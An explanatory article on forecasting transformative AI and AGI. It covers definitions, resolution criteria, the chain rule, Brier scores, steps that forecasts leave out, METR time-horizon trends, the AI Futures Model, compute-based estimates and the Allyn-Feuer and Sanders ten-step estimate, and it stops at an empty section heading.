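# Breaking forecasts of transformative AI into conditional stages, and testing them with public bets

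## What a forecast of transformative AI says and how forecasts are scored

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Published forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself, partly because they leave some steps unstated, and partly because they use the same name for different events.

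Forecasters have two common remedies. They can split the forecast into stages (events that must all happen for the outcome to occur) and put a probability on each, or they can make predictions about nearer events and let other people score those predictions or bet against them. Both remedies depend on a little probability theory and a clear description of the event.

### What counts as transformative AI or AGI

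Holden Karnofsky (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), originally defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that a technology can meet in any of several ways. One is AI that could do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Another is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. AI-centred surveillance or weapons would also count if they drove the transition themselves.

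Karnofsky conceded that the detailed version is far from precise and that neither version strictly implies the other. The clause about wages, for example, concerns what a system can do, so a developer could meet it in a laboratory years before economic statistics showed anything like an industrial revolution. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term even more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

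Karnofsky's later series, *Forecasting transformative AI*, described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". It focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most tasks that people can do. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the less restrictive term, since a system that only accelerated science could change the world while lacking many human abilities. Definitions of AGI differ, mainly over cost, physical work and deployment. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043, and described AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all" economically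 and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives cost little weight. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-5 at 57% of the way there.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, though software can spread much faster than electric motors did.

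Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents may have pictured people keeping some jobs that machines could do better, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions.

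### Why a date needs resolution criteria

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. If someone in 2020 had given a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, Huang would now say that the event had happened. A grader using the contest's wording would first want evidence about whether AI can do nearly all valuable tasks, and at what cost. The forecast can't be scored until somebody chooses a grader, and by then people know which forecasters each choice would favour.

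In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definitions. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the performance-based family. It did not support the claim under three others, and the result under the economic family was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem fairly but is not a validated result.

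The usual fix is to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened, before anyone makes a forecast. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a well-known question on the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on another platform, reproduces the criteria. A single unified system must:

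- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it, with text, images and audio allowed;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject of a broad question-and-answer test and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

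This list of tests is much easier to grade than a "qualitatively different future", but it describes a different event. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, considers the list too strict because it includes robotics and too loose because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The choice of list also affects the forecast date. Around mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030 for this question and September 2027 for a companion question on a "weakly general" system.

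Written criteria still leave some room for judgement. The general AI question can also resolve on a credible statement by a system's developers, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. People can also disagree about test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Sometimes the rules produce no answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a question about a Turing-test competition, closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

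### The chain rule

Once the event is clear, a forecaster can break it into stages. A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A has happened. The joint probability, that all the stages happen, follows from the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The formula is exact, however strongly the events are linked, because it follows from applying the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), twice. The result can still be wrong if people put inaccurate probabilities into it.

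Suppose there is a 10% chance of heavy snow tomorrow morning. If it snows heavily, the school closes 80% of the time, and if both happen, a parent misses work 75% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.06, or 6%.

Suppose the parent had instead looked up how often each event happens across all winter mornings. The school also closes on 1% of mornings without heavy snow, so it closes on 8.9% of mornings overall. The parent misses work on 2% of mornings when snow has not closed the school, and on about 7.8% of mornings overall. Multiplying these unconditional figures gives 0.10 × 0.089 × 0.078, or about 0.07%. This is too low by a factor of more than 80, because snow causes the closure and the closure causes the missed work. Multiplying unconditional figures can also give an answer that is too high. If two sprinters each have a 40% chance of winning the same race outright,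 multiplying gives a 16% chance that both win, but the true chance is zero because only one can win outright.

Karnofsky's forecast has this conditional form. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI this century at two-thirds. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying the three gives a chance of at least about 17%. Three stages is few for this literature; one forecast for 2043 has ten.

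### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was good, so judging it takes a set of forecasts. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated in the long run but has no discrimination. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened, and it requires both calibration and discrimination.

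The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gives it as:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecast on question i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 means the forecaster was certain of the wrong answer every time, and forecasting 50% on every question gives 0.25.

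Here are three invented forecasters on the same five questions, with the squared gap in brackets.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% (0.01) | 40% (0.36) | 100% (0) |
| 2 | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 40% (0.36) | 100% (0) |
| 3 | No | 70% (0.49) | 40% (0.16) | 100% (1) |
| 4 | No | 20% (0.04) | 40% (0.16) | 0% (0) |
| 5 | No | 10% (0.01) | 40% (0.16) | 0% (0) |
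| **Brier score** | | **0.118** | **0.240** | **0.200** |

Ana and Cleo were each on the right side of 50% on four of the five questions, but Ana scores better because she was less sure about question 3. Ben forecast 40% for every question and two of the five events happened, so he is perfectly calibrated on this set, but he has the worst score.

If we group the forecasts by stated probability, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the questions were. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. The last term is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Ben has no calibration error and no discrimination, so his score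 is 0.24. Cleo has a calibration error of 0.067, because only two of the three events she called certain happened, and discrimination of 0.107, so her score is 0.067 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.20.

Five questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and Ana used each probability only once. Even fifty questions can produce a misleading ranking. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random error added to their forecasts beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments of that size. Scores from different sets of questions are also not directly comparable, because some sets are easier.

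Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21, while saying 90% raises it to 0.25 and saying 100% raises it to 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

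Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't encourage honest forecasts. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, from saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

### An event that happens once, years from now

Scoring works well when questions are plentiful and answers come quickly. Lu used 464 Metaculus questions, with an average of 38 days between forecast and answer. Superforecasters are generalists who earned that name through high accuracy on short-range questions like these in forecasting tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found limited evidence that their advantage extends to technical fields like AI or to long-range questions.

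Transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all, and possibly decades from now. Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of who had forecast well, and it would come too late to help anybody plan. The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%. If AGI arrives by then, the judge at 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the judge at 45% gets 0.30. If it does not, they get 0.01 and 0.20. An observer who started out evenly split between the two judges' views should end up about 82% in favour of the higher forecast if AGI arrives by 2043, and only about 62% in favour of the lower one if it does not.

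A forecast for 2043 therefore has to be tested indirectly. If it consists of stages, some may resolve by 2030, and critics can dispute each stage's probability separately in the meantime. Forecasters can also answer questions about next year or accept bets. The odds of a bet set a break-even probability, and a bettor expects to profit only if their own estimate is higher. In either case, someone still has to show that the nearer event bears on the distant one. A person could predict next year's benchmark scores very well but have little idea how quickly hospitals, factories or governments will adopt the same systems.

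## Steps that a forecast leaves out and so treats as certain

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that by 2035 AI will be able to do almost any office job, and concludes that there is an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035. The conclusion also requires that companies can afford the systems, manufacturers make enough chips to run them, and governments let people use them. By the chain rule, the forecaster should multiply the 80% by the probability of each further event, given the events before it. The answer stays at 80% only if all of those probabilities are 1. By leaving these steps out, the forecaster has treated them as certain, perhaps without thinking about them.

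Small doubts about the missing steps add up quickly. This table shows what an 80% forecast becomes once it includes those steps, if all of them are equally likely.

| Chance of each missing step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 78% | 76% | 72% |
| 95% | 72% | 62% | 48% |
| 90% | 65% | 47% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 9% |

Adding five missing steps lowers the forecast to about 62% if each step is 95% likely, and to about 26% if each is 80% likely. To keep the forecast above 50%, each step would have to be at least about 91% likely. Few people would mention a 9% risk in an argument about the next decade, which may be one reason forecasts leave such steps out.

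These percentages are conditional, so they are often higher than they first appear. If AI can do almost any office job by 2035, investors will probably have kept paying for chips until then, so a chip shortage is less likely in that world than in general. The outcome must also require the step. A recession, for example, might slow AI down without stopping it. If a forecaster gives 80% without a recession and 50% with one, and thinks a recession is 30% likely, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 71%. Treating "no recession" as a necessary step would give 56%, which is too low.

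### What forecasters tend to leave out

Most omissions fall into three kinds. One kind covers the steps between a capability and an affordable, widely used product. A system may do a task in a demonstration but cost too much, or fail too often, for a company to rely on it. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives evidence in both directions. Anthropic's sales reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and the company probably charged more than twice what it cost to answer a prompt, so customers find some AI work worth buying. But models still struggled to run businesses, including a real café and shop where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

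Forecasters also leave out physical and political conditions, such as the supply of chips, electricity and robots for manual work, and permission to proceed. The world's computing power for AI was roughly tripling each year in mid-2026, but according to Wiblin the number of machines that print the chips was growing by only 20% a year. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues have proposed that the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until about 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), they put the chance of something like this at 5–20%, which is high enough to affect forecasts of superintelligence in the early 2030s.

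The remaining kind is the assumption that a trend will continue without a war, a slump or a change of policy. Over five and a half months, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised 8,400%. Wiblin calculates that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal current world GDP in early 2028. Growth obviously has to slow before then, but the same assumption is much easier to overlook when the projection is less absurd. Sarma and colleagues do state that their analysis largely assumes current investment and improvement will persist, and they list a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the things that could prove it wrong.

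### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces probably the most widely used trend in AI forecasting. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is just over six doublings beyond that, so at this pace models would reach it in about 22 months, around September 2028.

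Someone who concludes that AI will replace software engineers in September 2028 has skipped several steps. First, the trend in horizons has to hold for six more doublings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and have grown much faster since then, so by this rule the faster pace might last into 2029, which would be just long enough.

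The other missing steps lie between METR's tasks and the job of a software engineer. Wiblin points out that:

- the tasks are fairly cleanly specified, and AI companies find such work easiest to train for because a computer can check the answers;
- the people who set the comparison times had never seen the code before, and staff who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time;
- a 50% success rate is far too low for a company that wants to dismiss its engineers;
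- coding is only one part of AI research, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it.

On an exponential trend, some of these matter less than they seem to. If the human times are ten times too long, models need another 3.3 doublings, which takes only a year at the current pace. Reliability is harder to deal with. METR's internal rule of thumb is that, among tasks a model has a 50% chance of completing, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. Wiblin also thinks that progress on the long, messy projects in AI research could lag behind progress on coding by many years. METR's curve covers clean tasks, so it can't be used to estimate that lag.

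### The stages and assumptions of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has written down far more of the steps. Its model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.
2. AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete.
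3. AI improves itself. This leads to AI that can match or beat leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and then to superintelligence, which is much better at it than any human.

The inputs include growth in computing power, the number of human researchers, how much AI already speeds up their work, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Data support some of the values, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses. The forecasters run many simulations with different values to get a range of dates.

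At first the group dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and gives a date of May 2028.

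The first of those numbers is very uncertain. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, which would make the date earlier, September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and it would delay the date to spring 2030.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post found a missing step here. Engineers could become 20 times faster and still be essential, if there were something only they could do. The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. The authors consider the alternative unrealistic and may well be right, but the model gives it a probability of zero.

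In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In July, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. According to a comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his median for AI matching top experts was less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029.

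All the August dates are conditional on AI advancing "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project admits that it was previously unclear about this. Its supplementary documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors had not thought much about it and some were explicitly assuming no slowdown. Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to adjust for possible slowdowns themselves. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If a serious political slowdown before then had a 15% chance of happening and would halve his figure, the unconditional chance would be about 56%.

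The model also implicitly assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, which may make its dates too early. It leaves out the automation of chip research and production, which could speed up the later stages. Omissions can therefore bias a forecast in either direction, because leaving out a necessary step makes the estimated probability too high, while leaving out another route to the same outcome makes it too low.

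The AI Futures Project's corrections to its own model show how much an unstated assumption can shift a forecast. With median inputs, its April 2025 model put a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. Its December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group attributes about one of those five years to computing power for experiments, which the old model left out. Another two came from a smaller effect of automation on research before the milestone, partly because the group had assumed in the old model, without realising it, that software improvements would not get harder to find. The other two came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and from new estimates of other inputs.

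Stating every assumption makes a model more complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, against 8 in its own. One of the 33 controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR does not endorse that much sensitivity. But because the assumption is a number in a public model, critics can change it and see how the date moves, which they couldn't do if it had been left unstated.

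### Estimates based on computing power

Earlier forecasters often used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, then predicted that AGI would arrive when that much became available. The AI Futures Project traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

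Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, rather than to run it. She also converted expected progress in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computing power, and reached a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

Even with enough computing power, someone must still find a suitable training method and the data to go with it. If the forecast is about transformative AI, the trained system must then change the economy. An author who gets a date from computing power alone has given all these steps a probability of 1.

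Compute-based forecasts also depend heavily on trends continuing. *Direct Approach*, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI with Epoch's own inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of these inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Epoch had assumed that spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied only 6% to 11%. The superforecasters also expected much slower progress in algorithms. The 29-year gap between their median and Epoch's came from different assumptions about whether these two trends would continue.

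More cautious inputs were not necessarily better. Another model of this type, by Tom Davidson, originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good record overall, despite everything it leaves out.

### Two survey questions with dates 69 years apart

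In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming "fully automatable". Sarma and colleagues report that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so the gap between them had shrunk from 104 years to 69.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour needs economic deployment as well as capability. If that were the whole explanation, adoption would be a step that the question about tasks left unstated and the question about labour included. But the wording doesn't really support this, because on a literal reading both questions concern what machines could do. An occupation can be "fully automatable" while people still do it, just as a shop can be ready to install self-checkouts and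 keep its cashiers.

Question wording does affect the answers. People give different dates when asked for the year that matches a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to fifteen years for a single definition, far too little to explain a 69-year gap. That leaves the explanations from 80,000 Hours, that respondents answered carelessly or that they pictured people keeping their jobs anyway. If respondents were imagining customers, laws and unions when they read about occupations, then the wording prompted them to consider steps they had skipped when they read about tasks. The medians alone can't show whether this happened. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for transformative AI is adding the step from capability to economic change themselves.

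### When the number already allows for missing steps

A forecast that lists few steps isn't necessarily overconfident, because the forecaster can lower the final probability to allow for steps left out. Lowering it again for each omitted step that someone names would then count the same risk twice. Similarly, a builder who has listed eight weeks of work may quote ten to allow for problems, and would be foolish to add more weeks for each problem a customer can name.

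Lifland does so openly. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 with his inputs, but he set his own at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. He made these adjustments partly because an earlier model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he was glad he had stuck to 2030. Halstead also lowered his probability for January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60% because he thought 70% was too confident. This is equivalent to adding one unlisted step with a probability of 86%.

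Some forecasts don't use a list of steps. *Semi-informative Priors*, an Open Philanthropy report described by Karnofsky, based its estimates only on how long people had tried to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such problems, gives the chance of at least one success in the next k years after n years of failure as k / (n + k + 1). With 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2021, the chance of success by 2036 would be 15/81, or about 19%. The report extended this kind of reasoning, and its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These figures already account for unknown obstacles, which are part of why nobody had succeeded in 65 years. Multiplying the 8% by a separate probability for each obstacle would count many of them twice.

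Outsiders often can't tell whether a forecast includes an allowance for the steps it leaves out, or how big that allowance is. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder followed the model closely. He made it slightly more confident, because the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and one month earlier, to reflect how *AI 2027* had fared so far. Agreement between the three methods is some evidence about coding progress, but little evidence about steps that all of them leave out. A war over Taiwan, for example, would delay all three dates. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its authors may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

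### Working backwards from the resolution criteria

A critic can find the missing steps by asking what must happen immediately before someone can declare the written criteria met, then working backward step by step to the present. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did something close to this. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without a precise test. The post supplied one, worked out what progress in the meantime would have to look like for the prediction to be likely, and gave the prediction a probability of about 6%.

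Working backwards from different outcomes gives very different lists of required steps. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI must be reliable, cover all of the work and cost less than it is worth, and the company must have enough chips to run it. This outcome doesn't require robots, regulatory approval of AI surgeons or outside customers, so a short argument from coding trends could reasonably support a high probability. An economic change comparable to the industrial revolution also depends on thousands of other employers, physical work and the law, and coding trends cover only a small part of that list.

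The critic then has to find out which of these steps the forecaster's number already includes. Some forecasters state a condition, as the AI Futures Project now does about government action, and readers have to supply their own probability for it. Others, like Lifland, say they have already lowered their number to allow for unknown problems, and a critic who discounts for those problems again will get an answer that is too low.

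If the forecaster has explained neither, the critic can ask what the probability would be if chips, permission and the rest were guaranteed. If the forecaster started at 80% and the answer is still 80%, the forecast treated those steps as certain. If the answer rises to 95%, the forecast already allowed for them, and if the outcome can't happen without them, it implied a joint probability of about 84% for them (0.80 / 0.95). The critic and the forecaster can then argue about whether 84% is right.

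## Two forecasts built as chains of conditional steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) in Open Philanthropy's essay contest. The paper lists ten events that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. They gave each event a probability conditional on the earlier ones and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%, far below the contest judges' range of about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a physicist who had advised chip companies, was a research engineer at OpenAI.

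The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already used the same method to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Only the first of his six steps is about when the technology arrives.

### The threshold and the ten steps

The contest defined AGI as AI that does "nearly all" valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned this into AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour. AI could progress enormously without meeting that threshold, and an AGI that was superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven in its abilities, could also miss it. Sanders said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser event, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubled world GDP.

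The table gives their ten probabilities, with a running product to show where the total falls most.

| Event by 2043 | Probability given the earlier events | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots, built at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
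| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of these probabilities look moderate on their own. Their geometric mean is about 58%, and ten steps at 58% each give the same 0.4%. The geometric mean would have to be about 79% for a total of 10%, and about 93% for a total of 50%.

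### Algorithms and the speed of learning

The 60% is the chance that by 2043 researchers will have algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Sanders called higher figures "completely reasonable" but couldn't justify anything near 100%. He argued that twenty years is not long and that AI scientists have often been overconfident about the pace of progress.

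Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found it hard to say what this 60% measured, because better hardware can make up for worse software. Another reader imagined training a model with 10^50 operations, an impossibly large amount, on all the data people have ever produced and every computer game. He gave the algorithms of 2023 about an 80% chance of reaching AGI that way. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. The answers matter because someone who thinks hardware is the real obstacle would give the algorithms step a probability near 100% and put most of their doubt into the cost step.

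METR's time horizons have grown since 2023, which is a reason to raise the 60% estimate, but they mostly cover software tasks, while this step requires algorithms that can learn nearly every job.

The 40% for fast learning depends heavily on when those algorithms arrive. Sanders pointed out that if they arrive in 2038, developers have only about four years to train AGIs for nearly every job, while people spend decades learning theirs. He agreed that this step would not have been an obstacle if AGI had existed in 2023.

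Even so, Christiano thought 40% was far too low. Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, and he expected 10,000 copies to cut the elapsed time at least tenfold. Even without parallel copies, an AI that needed 20 years of human-like experience to learn research would need only two years if it ran at ten times human speed.

Sanders replied that the slow part is the repeated rounds of deployment, not updating the model. Developers must deploy the system, gather data, train on it and then deploy the system again with a new strategy for gathering more. They can't run all the rounds at once, because each depends on the one before. A program can master the board game Go in days because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but car companies had to spend billions on test fleets and human supervisors. He struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming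 instructor by practising on children in parallel. He suggested that AI could get round the problem by mastering AI research first, then using it to learn everything else more quickly. He was fairly open to a higher probability for this step, but said Allyn-Feuer was less open to one.

### How the cost step gets to 16%

The lowest of the ten probabilities depends on how much computing power an AGI needs and how much of it $25 an hour will buy, both of which are uncertain.

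Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the first on the brain. They inferred that each synapse does about a million operations a second from the computation an artificial neural network needs to imitate a single biological neuron fairly precisely. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a brain would do the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. An early AGI could be much more or much less efficient than a brain, so they widened the range to 10^16–10^25.

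Rough arithmetic shows why this leads to a low probability. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second and rents for a few dollars an hour, so $25 an hour buys around 10^16 operations a second. The paper also considers a hypothetical "X100" chip that is 100 times as cost-effective, which would take an improvement of about 26% a year for 20 years. That chip would raise the figure to 10^18, still 100 to 1,000 times less than the brain estimate. The step therefore succeeds mainly if AGI needs far less computing power than the paper's estimate for a brain.

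To combine the two quantities, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible requirement by the chance that hardware will be cheap enough to meet it, then adds up the results. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Operations per second needed | Chance that this is the requirement | Chance that $25 an hour buys it by 2043 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^17 | 20% | 70% | 14% |
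| About 10^19 | 30% | 7% | 2% |
| 10^21 or more | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | **16%** |

Almost all of the total comes from the top row. If the forecaster doubled the probability of that row to 40% and cut that of the bottom row to 30%, the total would rise to 30%, even with the same outlook for hardware.

The real estimate is sensitive in the same way. Sanders said that lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure a bit because, for instance, a smaller network might imitate a neuron equally well, and it probably takes many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron.

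Christiano tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars. He read the paper as giving less than a 15% chance that an AI using 10^17 operations a second could match a brain by 2043. If driving takes about a tenth of a brain, the equivalent figure is 10^16, but existing self-driving cars used only about 10^14. If the paper's estimate were right, he argued, it should be shocking that such cars could work at all.

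Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted changing the forecast. He guessed that driving takes 1% of the brain, or 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second, and widened this range to between 10^14 and 10^23, as the paper had done for AGI. The actual figure is at the bottom of that range, which he found surprising but not stunning. He added that the cars had taken more than a decade to develop, and that they still learned more slowly than people and coped worse with rare events, such as a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car. That is a fair point about driving, but the central estimate was still 10,000 times too high. Since the method missed by that much on driving, where people can check its answer, its range for AGI should probably extend further down.

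The price of hardware also depends on demand. Better chips make computing cheaper, but useful AI increases demand for it. The price of renting even the ageing H100 rose in 2026.

### Robots, chips and power

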